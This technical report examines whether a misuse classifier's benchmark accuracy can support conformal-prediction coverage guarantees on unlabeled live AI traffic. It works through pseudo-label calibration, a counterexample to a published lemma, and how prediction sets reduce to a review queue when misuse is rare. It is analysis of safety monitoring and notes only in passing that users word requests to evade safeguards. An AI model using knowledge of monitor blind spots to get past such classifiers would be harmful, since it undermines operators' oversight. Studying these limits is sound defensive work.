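# Coverage guarantees for misuse classifiers on unlabeled live traffic: can benchmark accuracy support them?

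## Misuse flags, accuracy and coverage

A misuse classifier is a model that labels a request to an AI system, the system's reply, or the whole exchange as harmful or harmless under a written policy. Companies that serve AI models run such classifiers over their traffic to block some exchanges, send others to a reviewer, or act against an account. Developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of items with known correct labels. The classifier then runs on live traffic, where almost no item has a label.

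Suppose a misuse classifier gave the right verdict on 95% of a benchmark, and its operator wants to state how often it is right on live traffic of a million unlabeled conversations a day. The operator could reuse the 95% figure if the traffic resembled the benchmark closely enough, but can't check it by counting errors, because the traffic has no labels. A theorem in *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (Flechsig and Pilz, 2025) appears to offer a solution, since it turns an accuracy figure and unlabeled data into a kind of guarantee called coverage. Whether a benchmark figure can support such a guarantee depends on what accuracy and coverage each mean, and on where the labels come from.

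### What the classifier returns, and who decides what is true

OpenAI's moderation service for developers is a typical live example. For each text or image, it returns a score between 0 and 1 in each of 13 harm categories, such as harassment or instructions for self-harm, plus a single true-or-false field named "flagged". The score is the model's confidence that the content belongs to the category. A cutoff turns scores into verdicts. With a cutoff of 0.5, for example, the classifier flags everything that scores 0.5 or more. Lowering the cutoff catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones, so any accuracy figure applies to only one cutoff. It also applies to only one version of the model, and OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model. It warns developers who have built their own rules on the scores that they may need to recalibrate those rules.

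From here on, the classifier gives each item a probability p of being harmful and 1 − p of being harmless. Its verdict is "harmful" (a flag) when p reaches the cutoff.

Developers traditionally build a classifier by collecting thousands of examples, labeling them under a policy, and training on the result, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes. The classifier learns the policy only from these examples. The gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take the policy's text as input alongside the content, so a developer can rewrite the policy without retraining. OpenAI has found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models.

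Evaluating a misuse classifier requires true labels. Safety for a language model has no agreed formal definition, and nobody can check a policy written in ordinary English the way one checks a proof. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) therefore defines the true label as whatever an "oracle" returns, meaning human annotators or a large language model (LLM) judge who are given the policy. The paper's LLM judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-Nano, agreed with human labels on about 92% of the items in one safety dataset and 93% in another. Kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.838 and 0.766 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge and the human labels thus disagreed on 7 to 8% of items, more than the 5% error rate of the operator's classifier, so its 95% accuracy means little unless one knows who supplied the labels.

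Accuracy also depends on what counts as a match. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an accuracy of 46.3% for the larger model. The test applied several policies to each text at once, and the model scored only if it matched the reference label under every one of them, so 46.3% is a better result than it would be on a single question with two answers.

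### Why nobody has labels for live traffic

Sandoval and Topcu note that an oracle that works well offline is impractical to run on every live item. The obvious reason is cost. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem at Pinterest, where human review was so expensive and slow that the platform was studied infrequently. Violations are also often rare, so a plain random sample may contain too few of them to be useful. Pinterest now has an LLM label a daily sample at less than a tenth of the former cost. People still have to check the LLM against a set of items labeled by policy experts, and even this cheaper system labels only a sample of the stream.

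Besides cost, privacy rules may put the labels out of reach, as Mazuelas (2025) points out in *Split Conformal Classification with Unsupervised Calibration*. Flechsig and Pilz consider a user who receives a trained model but, for data protection reasons, none of the labeled data behind it. In misuse monitoring, some users also deliberately word unsafe requests to get past the safeguard, a difficulty that *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) mentions alongside the cost of labels. Labels from earlier requests may then be a poor guide to new ones.

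Published benchmark figures don't show how well a classifier performs on live traffic. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) dates from June 2026, but its performance figures are from the model's release in September 2024 and cover only public datasets. OpenAI also trained and tested the model on production data, but the figures don't include those test results.

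### Five numbers from one table

Suppose the operator's benchmark held 1,000 conversations, half of them harmful, and the classifier did this (the counts are invented for illustration):

| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 470 | 20 | 490 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 480 | 510 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all items whose verdict equals the true label: (470 + 480) / 1,000, or 95%. Write it as 1 − β, so that β, the error rate, is 5%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, 470 / 500 or 94%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, 20 / 500 or 4%. Precision looks at the table from the other side and asks what share of the flags are right: 470 / 490, about 96%. Prevalence, written π, is the share of items that are truly harmful, here 50%. (Some platforms weight prevalence by exposure.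 Dobi and colleagues count views, so a violating post that a thousand people saw weighs a thousand times as much as one that a single person saw.)

Accuracy equals π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − false-positive rate), which here is 0.5 × 0.94 + 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.95. It therefore depends both on how the classifier performs on harmful and harmless items and on the mix of those items, which the benchmark's creators chose. Real traffic usually contains a much smaller share of harmful items, so precision can be much lower there even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same.

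### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that attach a guarantee to the output of any classifier, accurate or not. Instead of a single label, it returns a set of labels called a prediction set. The guarantee concerns coverage, which is how often the set contains the true label. The user picks a tolerated miss rate α, and the method aims for coverage of at least 1 − α.

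The common version is split conformal prediction, so named because it uses separate data to train the classifier and to set a threshold. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure. It requires a trained classifier and n labeled items that were not used in training, called the calibration data. Each calibration item gets a nonconformity score, which measures how badly a label fits the item. The score is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. If a conversation was harmful and the classifier gave "harmful" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.03. If it gave "harmful" only 0.10, the score is 0.90. The n scores are sorted from smallest to largest, and the threshold is the score in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". For a new item,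 the procedure computes a score for every possible label and returns each label that scores at or below the threshold.

Here is a run with 19 labeled conversations and α = 0.1. Suppose the sorted scores are

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.17, 0.20, 0.24, 0.29, 0.35, 0.44, 0.62, 0.91.

The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th score, 0.62, and a label enters the prediction set if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 0.38. A new conversation with p = 0.97 has a score of 0.03 for "harmful" and 0.97 for "harmless", so its set is {harmful}. One with p = 0.55 has scores of 0.45 and 0.55 and gets both labels, so the result is inconclusive. With a laxer α of 0.2, the threshold would be the 16th score, 0.35, and the second conversation would get an empty set because both its scores are above 0.35.

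A smaller α needs more labeled data. At α = 0.04 the position is 20, but there are only 19 scores. By convention, the method then returns every label for every item, which always includes the correct label but is uninformative. An operator who wants 99% coverage needs at least 99 labeled items before the method can exclude any label.

### Why the coverage holds

The argument relies on ranks. If we knew the true label of a twentieth conversation from the same source as the other 19, we could compute its score under that label. The prediction set contains the true label exactly when this score is at or below the threshold, which is the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores.

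If all 20 scores are sorted from smallest to largest and no two are equal, the new score is at or below the 18th smallest calibration score exactly when it ranks among the first 18. If nothing distinguishes the new conversation from the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, so the chance is 18 / 20, or 90%. In general, the new score has a chance of k / (n+1) of falling at or below the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, and with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ that chance is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise the coverage, and without them it can't exceed 1 − α by more than 1 / (n+1).

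The argument does not depend on the quality of the classifier, so a useless classifier gets the same coverage as a good one. Its prediction sets, however, rule out few labels. With two labels, for example, a set that always contains both has perfect coverage.

The argument assumes that all 20 places are equally likely, an assumption called exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random items as exchangeable if shuffling it in any way leaves its joint probability distribution unchanged. Informally, the items are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, and so do random draws without replacement from a finite pool. An operator who picks 20 conversations at random from one day's million, has people label 19, and applies the method to the last one therefore meets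 this assumption.

The assumption is also why calibration data is kept out of training. A classifier tends to fit its training items better than new ones, so the training items get lower scores. Calibrating on them would set the threshold too low, and the miss rate on new items would exceed α. Calibrating on a benchmark that had leaked into the training data would cause the same problem.

### An average over items, and one flag

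Coverage of 90% is an average over possible calibration sets. A different 19 conversations would have given a different threshold, and the long-run coverage for any one threshold is a fixed number that may lie below 90%. For independent draws, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the spread of this coverage, which works out to a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration items. With 1,000 items, Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that coverage typically lands between 88% and 92%. Mazuelas argues that a guarantee for a single calibration set is more relevant in practice, because an operator has only one.

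The guarantee also averages over incoming items, and more data doesn't change that. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the prediction sets always contain the truth for group A and never for group B, coverage is exactly 90%, as promised, but the method is useless for group B. The rank argument doesn't rule this out, and harmful conversations could be in the same position as group B.

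An operator who sees the set {harmful} for one conversation can't conclude that the conversation is harmful with probability 90%, because the guarantee applies to the whole stream of sets, including the many that read {harmless}. The rank argument doesn't establish precision, the fraction of flags that are correct. Coverage of 1 − α for every individual input would be a much stronger guarantee, but no method can achieve it in full generality. Class-conditional coverage, which is computed only among items of one true class, such as the harmful ones, is less demanding. Split conformal prediction can provide it by using a separate threshold for each class, but the operator then needs enough labeled harmful conversations to set the threshold for the harmful class.

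The operator cannot yet guarantee even average coverage. Live conversations have no labels, so the operator can't compute their scores, and the labeled benchmark items come from a different source and an earlier date, in a mix that somebody chose. If 19 benchmark scores were ranked together with one traffic score, there would be no reason to think the traffic score was equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places. Adding a hundred thousand benchmark items would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong threshold. To use the method as it stands, the operator has to draw conversations from the traffic and pay somebody to label them.

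## The coverage theorem for unlabeled data

Flechsig and Pilz work around the missing labels with one change to split conformal prediction. Wherever the usual procedure needs the true label of a calibration item, their method uses the classifier's prediction.

1. Take a trained classifier and n unlabeled items that it did not train on.
2. Run the classifier on each item and treat its prediction as the label.
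3. Compute the nonconformity score of that predicted label.
4. Set the threshold from these n scores and build prediction sets for new items in the usual way.

A label that a classifier supplies in this way is often called a pseudo-label. Angelman, Nizhar and Goldberger (2025) published the same idea in the same month in *Calibrating Without Labels*, for people who move a classifier to a new kind of data and no longer have its training data.

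Suppose the operator no longer has the labels for the 19 conversations in the earlier example and scores each one against the classifier's predicted label instead. The classifier was right about 17 of them, so their scores stay the same. It was wrong about the two with the highest scores, 0.62 and 0.91. It had given their true labels probabilities of 0.38 and 0.09 and the wrong labels 0.62 and 0.91, so these conversations now score 0.38 and 0.09. The 18th smallest score falls from 0.62 to 0.38, which means a label now needs a probability of at least 0.62 to enter the prediction set, up from 0.38. The conversation with p = 0.55, which got both labels before, now gets an empty set.

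### The theorem and a short proof

The theorem is that if a classifier has accuracy 1 − β, sets built this way contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α − β, for any α between 0 and 1. If the classifier's error rate is 5% and the operator picks α = 0.05, the probability is at least 90%.

This holds only if the new item is exchangeable with the unlabeled calibration items and the classifier is fixed before anyone runs it on them. An operator can easily meet both conditions by drawing the calibration items from live traffic. The error rate β must also be the one that applies to the new item, and the error rate on live traffic can differ from the benchmark's.

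Regression models predict a number, such as a price, and are almost never exactly right. Flechsig and Pilz therefore use a broader property than accuracy, called (β̃, β)-exactness. Roughly, β̃ is how far a prediction may be from the truth, and β is how often the error may exceed β̃. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, so no tolerance is needed and the property reduces to an accuracy of 1 − β. The regression version of the theorem gives the same lower bound on coverage, 1 − α − β.

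The proof of the classification theorem is a few lines long. In it, q is the threshold, S̃ is the score of a new item's predicted label, and S is the score of its true label, which the operator doesn't know.

First, S̃ exceeds q with probability at most α. This follows from the rank argument of ordinary split conformal prediction, using predicted labels in place of true ones. The classifier labels the new item in the same way as the n calibration items, so the n + 1 scores are exchangeable.

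Second, S exceeds S̃ with probability at most β. If the prediction is right, the predicted and true labels are the same, so their scores are equal. The true label can score worse only if the classifier makes a mistake, which happens with probability β.

If neither of these things happens, then S ≤ S̃ ≤ q, and the true label is in the set. The set can therefore miss the true label only if at least one of them happens, and the probability of that is at most α + β. (Adding up the probabilities of separate failures in this way is called a union bound. It holds whether or not the failures tend to occur together.)

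The same argument appears in an appendix to Siahkali, Verma and Gupta's *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026). Their floor uses the ramp loss in place of β. The ramp loss counts each wrong prediction as 1 and adds something for correct predictions with a narrow margin, so it is never smaller than the error rate, and their floor is never higher than the one with β. They accept this because the ramp loss changes smoothly with the input, which lets them bound how much it can grow when the data shifts.

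### A mistake in the published proof

In their September 2025 paper, Flechsig and Pilz use a longer argument that compares the threshold computed from predicted labels with the one that the true labels would have given. They claim in Lemma 2 that the first is at least as high as the second with probability 1 − β. If this were true, sets based on predicted labels would usually be at least as large as sets based on true labels, which are known to have coverage of at least 1 − α.

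The lemma is false, as the following counterexample shows. The counterexample is new to this report, not a published criticism. Let U be the score of an item's predicted label and V the score of its true label. If a classifier is always completely certain and is wrong on 11.3% of items, then U is always 0, and V is 1 with probability β = 0.113 and 0 otherwise. U is at least as large as V on 88.7% of items, as the lemma requires.

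Take n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, so that the threshold is the score in position 951. The predicted labels all have a score of 0, so their threshold is 0. The true labels' threshold is also 0 only if at least 951 of their scores are 0, which allows at most 49 mistakes. The expected number of mistakes is 113, with a standard deviation of about 10. The chance of 49 or fewer is therefore below one in ten billion, but the lemma implies that it is at least 88.7%.

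The failing step treats an item chosen from the data as if it had been chosen in advance. The threshold from the true labels is the score of one calibration item. For an item picked without looking at the scores, the predicted label scores at least as high as the true label with probability 1 − β. But the item that sets the threshold is picked because its true label scores badly compared with the others, and true labels tend to score badly where the classifier was wrong. In the counterexample, that item is almost certainly misclassified.

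The theorem still holds because the short proof does not depend on comparing the two thresholds. In the counterexample, the method returns only the predicted label, so its coverage is 88.7%, above the floor of 83.7%.

In normal use, the thresholds are ordered the opposite way from the lemma. Suppose the score is one minus the probability and the classifier predicts its most probable label. The predicted label then has the lowest score of any label for that item, so replacing true labels with predicted ones can lower the scores and the threshold but can't raise either. Siahkali and colleagues derive the same ordering for a score based on the margin by which a label beats its best competitor. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score*, describe how this makes the threshold too low and reduces coverage.

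Sets calibrated on unlabeled traffic are never larger than sets calibrated on labeled traffic, although an operator who trusted the lemma would expect them to be at least as large most of the time.

### The height-and-weight example

Flechsig and Pilz's own example points the same way. They trained a classifier to assign people to one of four classes from their height and weight, using 6,000 people for training, 1,000 for calibration and 3,000 for testing. Its accuracy was 88.7%. With α = 0.05, they calibrated once with the true labels and once with the predicted ones:

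| | True labels | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Probability a label needs to enter the set | 0.174 | 0.575 |
| The same cutoff as a score threshold | 0.826 | 0.425 |
| Guaranteed coverage | 95% | 83.7% |
| Measured coverage | 95.1% | 86.8% |

According to the lemma, the threshold from predicted labels should have been at least 0.826, but it was 0.425. A single run can't refute a claim that allows for failure 11.3% of the time, but the ordering described above shows that the predicted-label threshold wouldn't have been the higher one in another run either.

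The measured coverage of 86.8% satisfies the theorem's lower bound, but it is lower than the classifier's accuracy of 88.7%. Always returning the single predicted label, without using the method, would therefore have given higher coverage.

The cutoff of 0.575 explains this. The four probabilities add up to 1, so at most one of them can reach 0.575, and each set contains either the predicted label or nothing. A set can therefore contain the true label only when the classifier is right, and some sets were empty even then. With the true labels, the cutoff was 0.174, so sets could include a second or third label when the classifier was uncertain about a person. Those extra labels raised coverage to 95.1%.

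We can break the numbers down further if we assume that the 88.7% describes the same 3,000 test people. The sets missed the true class for 13.2% of them. The classifier was wrong about 11.3%, so the other 1.9% were people it had classified correctly with a probability below 0.575. The threshold is designed to exclude the predicted label for about 5% of people, so roughly 3.1% must have been misclassified with a probability below 0.575. The union bound counts these people twice, once under α and once under β, so the floor is 3.1 points below the measured coverage.

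A different classifier with the same accuracy might have no such overlap. If all its errors were made with high confidence and all its low-confidence predictions were correct, α and β would add up and coverage would fall to the lower bound, up to rounding in the threshold. Raising the bound in general therefore requires knowing more about the classifier than its accuracy.

The general formula for this loss comes from Zhou and colleagues, who study calibration on a mixture of n labeled and N unlabeled items. The unlabeled items shift the coverage guarantee by N/(N+n) times the difference between two probabilities: that the true label's score is at or below the threshold, and that the score used in its place is. With no labeled items, the guarantee shifts by the full difference. For predicted labels, this difference equals the share of items where the predicted label is in the set and the true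 label isn't, so it lowers coverage by at most β. Zhou and colleagues reduce the loss by matching each unlabeled item to a labeled one with a similar predicted-label score, then adding the labeled item's gap between true and predicted score. This correction needs some labels, but their experiments used as few as 10 or 20.

Errors in predicted labels always push the threshold down, because they favor labels that the classifier already favors. Random labeling errors are often harmless or even make the sets too cautious, because a wrong label chosen without regard to the classifier tends to score badly, which raises the threshold. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (Sesia, Wang and Tong, 2024) found that imperfect human labels on a set of photographs made standard prediction sets too conservative. The paper's general theorem allows for errors of any kind, and coverage within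 a class can end up above or below the target. Its practical corrections, however, assume that once the true label is known, the item gives no further information about which wrong label it will get. Predicted labels break this assumption because the classifier computes them from the item.

How much this matters depends heavily on the classifier. Angelman and colleagues tested calibration on predicted labels across more than 100 changes of data source and found coverage comparable to what the true labels would have given. In other experiments, described below, coverage fell nearly 30 points short of its target.

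### Why unlabeled data is not enough by itself

An earlier negative result in *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) seems to rule out what Flechsig and Pilz achieve. The paper covers data in which each item comes with a set of labels known to contain the true one. For example, a shopper who buys one brand of milk reveals a favorite but not how they rank the other brands. An unlabeled item is the extreme case, where the set contains every possible label.

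Cauchois and colleagues prove that if a method uses only such data and guarantees coverage of 1 − α for any true distribution of labels, it must include, with probability at least 1 − α averaged over items, every label that the data does not rule out.

Suppose a method rarely includes "harmful" in its prediction set for some type of conversation. All conversations of that type could be harmful, and the unlabeled data would look exactly the same. The method would then return the same sets, and they would nearly always be wrong. The same argument applies to any other label, so to guarantee coverage whatever the true labels are, the method must include every label often.

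Prediction sets must therefore contain, on average, at least 1 − α times the number of possible labels. With a 90% target, that is at least nine labels per set when there are ten possible labels, and at least 1.8 when there are two. A method can meet the requirement by ignoring the data and including each label at random with probability 1 − α, but its sets then give the operator no information about the true label.

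Flechsig and Pilz's sets are much smaller than this because their floor only has to hold in worlds where the classifier's error rate is at most β. If all conversations of some type are harmful and the classifier passes them as harmless, β is larger and the floor is lower. The operator can't tell from the unlabeled data whether this is the case. The theorem's only information about the true labels is β, which someone has to obtain by comparing predictions with true labels or by making further assumptions about the data.

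### Weighting the possible labels

Mazuelas proposed a different method for unlabeled calibration in October 2025, a month after Flechsig and Pilz. It avoids the negative result by reusing the classifier's labeled training data.

He rejects calibrating on predicted labels as "naive" because the gap between actual and target coverage, which is the theorem's β, can be as large as the classifier's error rate. He argues that the gap is therefore small only when the classifier is already highly accurate, in which case the user has little need for conformal prediction.

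His method spreads a total weight of 1 across all the possible labels for each calibration item. For example, a conversation that counts as 0.8 harmless and 0.2 harmful contributes two scores, one for each label. The threshold is the weighted version of the usual quantile. If all the weight were on the true labels, the method would be ordinary split conformal prediction.

The weights have to come from somewhere, and Mazuelas chooses them so that the weighted calibration data looks as much as possible like the labeled training data. With n calibration items Xᵢ, m training items X̃ⱼ with labels Ỹⱼ, and weights wᵢ(y), the method solves

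minimize over w: the largest value, over all functions f in a family F, of | (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_y wᵢ(y) f(Xᵢ, y) − (1/m) Σⱼ f(X̃ⱼ, Ỹⱼ) |

Each f measures some feature of an item together with its label. For example, f could be 1 for a long conversation labeled harmful and 0 for anything else. If 3% of the training data consists of long harmful conversations, they should make up about 3% of the weighted calibration data too. The method looks for weights that bring the two datasets' averages close together for every f in the family at once. Statisticians use the same measure of distance to test whether two samples come from one source, so a good set of weights makes the two datasets indistinguishable by such a test. Users can also add constraints. In his experiments, Mazuelas required the weights to be consistent with an estimate of the classifier's loss, which adds some of the same information as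 β.

The method still computes all its scores on fresh items, and the training data affects only each score's weight, so this is not the same as calibrating on the training data.

He proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data, coverage is at least

1 − α − G − √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

The last term also appears when all the calibration labels are known, and accounts for random variation in which calibration set is drawn. G is added because the labels are unknown. It depends on how closely the optimization matched the two datasets, how well the functions in F can approximate the rule "this label is in the set", and how easily they can fit random noise. A richer family approximates the rule better but also fits more noise. With a suitable family, G shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n + 1/√m as both datasets grow, whereas Flechsig and Pilz's β stays the same no matter how much unlabeled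 data the operator collects.

Mazuelas compared the methods on nine public datasets. The table gives average coverage on four of them for a target of 90%, with one minus the probability as the score:

| Dataset | Classes | True labels | Mazuelas's weights | Predicted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 10 | 90% | 91% | 79% |
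| Forest cover types | 7 | 90% | 90% | 64% |
| Handwriting-style letter data | 26 | 90% | 86% | 72% |

On CIFAR-10, the classifier's error rate was 4%, so Flechsig and Pilz's floor for a 90% target is 86%. Calibration on predicted labels gave 89% coverage, which is above that floor. When Mazuelas raised the target to 95%, predicted labels gave 93% and his own method gave 96%. Both predicted-label results were below the classifier's accuracy of 96%. With a few thousand unlabeled calibration items, the coverage of Mazuelas's method on CIFAR-10 was very likely to be within two points of the 90% target. His method did worst on the letter data, as his theory predicts for a large number of classes.

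These results are better than Mazuelas's theorem can guarantee at the same scale. For the version of the method he used, with a standard Gaussian kernel (a common way to define the family F), 1,000 calibration items, 1,000 training items and δ = 0.1, G is at least 24 percentage points even in the most favorable case. The last term is about 4 points, so for a 90% target the guaranteed coverage is at most 62%. Reducing G to 2 points would take at least about 150,000 items of each kind. The comparison with Flechsig and Pilz's 86% isn't exact, because Mazuelas's guarantee holds with 90% confidence for the user's own calibration set, while theirs is an average over calibration sets. But an operator who needs a provable number and already has a trustworthy error rate of 4% would get a much higher one from Flechsig and Pilz's cruder method.

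More items also slow the optimization. With up to 10 classes and 3,000 calibration items, it took tens to hundreds of seconds on a desktop computer. Zhou and colleagues object that it can become impractical on large datasets because it has to find a weight for every combination of item and label. The method also requires the training data, so an operator who received only the trained model cannot use it.

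The biggest obstacle for a misuse classifier is that Mazuelas assumes the training, calibration and test items all come from the same distribution, and his method uses this assumption to compute the weights. If half of the training conversations were harmful, matching the live conversations to them would pull the weights toward treating half of the live conversations as harmful, even if the real share were one in a thousand.

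## What the guarantee says about a misuse flag

Flechsig and Pilz's theorem holds for any number of labels, and their example had four. A misuse flag has only two, harmful and harmless, so their method can improve very little on the label the classifier already gives.

### With two labels, each set is the verdict or empty

If the cutoff is 0.5, the verdict is the more probable label. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the verdict has a probability of at least 0.5 and a score of at most 0.5. The threshold comes from a list of such scores, so it is also at most 0.5. The other label always scores at least 0.5, so it can enter the set only when the conversation's p and the threshold are both exactly 0.5.

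*A critical assessment of conformal prediction methods applied in binary classification settings* (2020) lists four possible outputs for a conformal method with two labels: positive, negative, both and empty. Calibrating on predicted labels removes "both", except in ties. Each conversation then gets either the classifier's original verdict or an empty set.

An empty set never contains the true label, and a set that repeats the verdict contains it only if the verdict is right. So

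coverage = (1 − β) − (share of items with a correct verdict and an empty set)

Coverage therefore can't exceed the classifier's accuracy, and the theorem guarantees that it is at least 1 − α − β. If the classifier has a 5% error rate on live traffic and α is 0.05, coverage lies between 90% and 95%. An operator who skips the method and returns the plain verdict on every conversation gets exactly 95%, because coverage equals accuracy when every set holds one label, and needs no threshold or calibration data. A smaller α moves the method's coverage closer to the 95% limit.

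Calibration on true labels can give an uncertain conversation either both labels or an empty set, depending on the target. In the earlier example with 19 labeled conversations, the classifier was right about 89% of them. An uncertain conversation got both labels at the 90% target, which was slightly above that accuracy, and an empty set at the 80% target. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) reports a real case with empty sets. On a breast cancer dataset, almost 19% of the sets were empty and none held both labels, while the single-label sets were rarely wrong. The model was more accurate than its target required, so the method brought coverage down to the target by returning empty sets. Calibration on predicted labels scores a classifier against its own answers, so the classifier always appears to be right. Every target is then below its apparent accuracy, and the method can only give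 uncertain conversations empty sets, never both labels.

There are two exceptions besides ties. One is a calibration sample too small to exclude any label, which at α = 0.05 means fewer than 19 items. Unlabeled conversations are plentiful, so an operator has no reason to use a sample that small.

The other exception is a cutoff other than 0.5. An operator who wants to catch more misuse might flag every conversation with p of at least 0.2. A conversation with p = 0.3 then gets the verdict "harmful", which scores 0.7, while "harmless" scores 0.3. With a threshold of 0.4, the set is {harmless}, the opposite of the verdict. The theorem still holds, since its proof doesn't require the verdict to be the more probable label, but the sets and the flags no longer agree. If more than about α of the traffic is flagged at a probability below 0.5, the threshold rises above 0.5 and some sets can contain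 both labels. Rescaling the probabilities so that the cutoff is 0.5 avoids both problems and restores the two-label result, which the rest of this section assumes.

### Empty sets as a review queue

Operators can still use the empty sets. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats any set that is empty or contains more than one label as a refusal to answer, and an operator can pass refusals to an expert.

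Suppose the operator sends each conversation with an empty set to a human reviewer and, when counting coverage, treats it as if it had both labels. A set now misses the true label only if the classifier was wrong and also confident enough to keep the conversation out of the queue. Not every error is like that, so

coverage = (1 − β) + (share of items with a wrong verdict and an empty set)

which is at least 1 − β. The theorem's proof also bounds the length of the queue. Its first step shows that the predicted label scores above the threshold with probability at most α, and those are the items with empty sets. The rate for any one threshold can be slightly higher, but with 100,000 unlabeled conversations and α = 0.05 the standard deviation is below a tenth of a percentage point. On a million conversations a day, reviewers would get about 50,000.

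A queue chosen at random has the same floor of 1 − β, so the floor is no evidence that the queue contains the right conversations. If both α and β are 5%, random review catches 5% of the errors and raises coverage from 95% to 95.25%. Choosing by confidence does better if the classifier's mistakes cluster where it is unsure. This happened in Flechsig and Pilz's height-and-weight example, where counting the empty sets as full ones would have raised coverage from 86.8% to about 92%. If the classifier makes most of its mistakes with high confidence, choosing by confidence can do worse than choosing at random.

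A set is empty when neither label reaches a probability of 1 − q, where q is the threshold. The queue is therefore the least confident α of the traffic, and an operator could build much the same queue by sorting the day's conversations by confidence and taking the bottom 5%. Refusing to answer below a fixed confidence is known as Chow's rule and dates back to C. K. Chow's work in 1957. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe the rule as optimal, which is true only if the classifier's probabilities are correct. A classifier trained on data that is half harmful will tend to overstate the probability of harm on traffic where harm is rare.

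They also distinguish "novelty" rejections, where an item is unlike the training data, from "ambiguity" rejections, where both labels look plausible, and count empty sets as novelty. "Novelty" doesn't fit the score used here. The two probabilities add up to 1, so an empty set means that p is close to 0.5 and both labels look plausible. A new kind of misuse that the classifier confidently mistakes for ordinary conversation gets the set {harmless} and never reaches a reviewer.

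Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues' main result concerns the answers that remain. Let ε be the probability that a set misses the true label. An empty set is always a miss and a double set never is, so all the other misses come from single-label sets, and these are wrong with probability

(ε − share of empty sets) / (share of single-label sets)

With labeled calibration data, the user knows ε at least approximately and can count the sets on unlabeled items, which together give an estimate of the error rate among the remaining answers. With predicted labels, this estimate is badly wrong if the operator substitutes α for ε. The share of empty sets is itself about α, so the estimate comes out near zero. β implies only that the error rate among the remaining answers is at most β / (1 − α), or 5.3% in the operator's case. This bound is slightly higher than the 5% before any review, because the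 reviewers may have received only conversations that the classifier had already got right.

### Several harm categories

Some classifiers choose among more than two labels, such as "weapons", "malware" and "harmless". Two labels can enter a set together only if both have a probability of at least 1 − q, which requires the threshold q to be at least 0.5. The threshold gets that high when the top label has a probability of 0.5 or less on more than about α of the calibration items. Suppose q is 0.6 and a conversation gets 0.45 for weapons, 0.40 for malware and 0.15 for harmless. Its set is {weapons, malware}. If the conversation was about malware, the verdict of weapons is wrong, but the set still contains the true label. Coverage can exceed accuracy in such cases, although the theorem's floor remains 1 − α − β for any number of labels.

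This probably helps little on live traffic. Most conversations are easy to recognize as harmless, so a top probability below 0.5 should be unusual, and the operator would need a very small α to get any sets with two labels. The set {weapons, malware} also doesn't change the flag, since both labels are harmful. Some services score each category separately. OpenAI's moderation service does this for its 13 categories, so each one is a yes-or-no question and the two-label result applies to it.

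### Accuracy when misuse is rare

For a yes-or-no flag, a coverage claim is at best a claim about accuracy on live traffic. Even if the operator knew that accuracy exactly, they would still know very little about the flags, because accuracy doesn't show how the errors divide between harmful and harmless items.

Subtracting the earlier formula for accuracy from 1 gives the error rate, where π is again the share of items that are harmful:

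β = π × (1 − recall) + (1 − π) × (false-positive rate)

Take a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and run it on a million items from a half-harmful benchmark and on a million live conversations of which one in a thousand is harmful:

| | Benchmark, 50% harmful | Live traffic, 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 450,000 | 900 |
| Harmful, missed | 50,000 | 100 |
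| Harmless, flagged | 25,000 | 49,950 |
| Harmless, not flagged | 475,000 | 949,050 |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Precision | 94.7% | 1.8% |
| Accuracy of a classifier that never flags | 50% | 99.9% |

Accuracy goes up, but precision falls from 94.7% to 1.8%, so only about one in 56 flagged live conversations is harmful. Only 100 of the 50,050 errors are missed misuse, so accuracy on this traffic depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. If recall dropped from 90% to zero and nothing else changed, accuracy would fall by 0.09 percentage points.

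A classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, and the coverage theorem still applies to it. If it gives every conversation the same tiny probability of harm, every prediction set is {harmless}. At α = 0.05, its guaranteed coverage is 94.9% and its actual coverage is 99.9%, both higher than the working classifier's.

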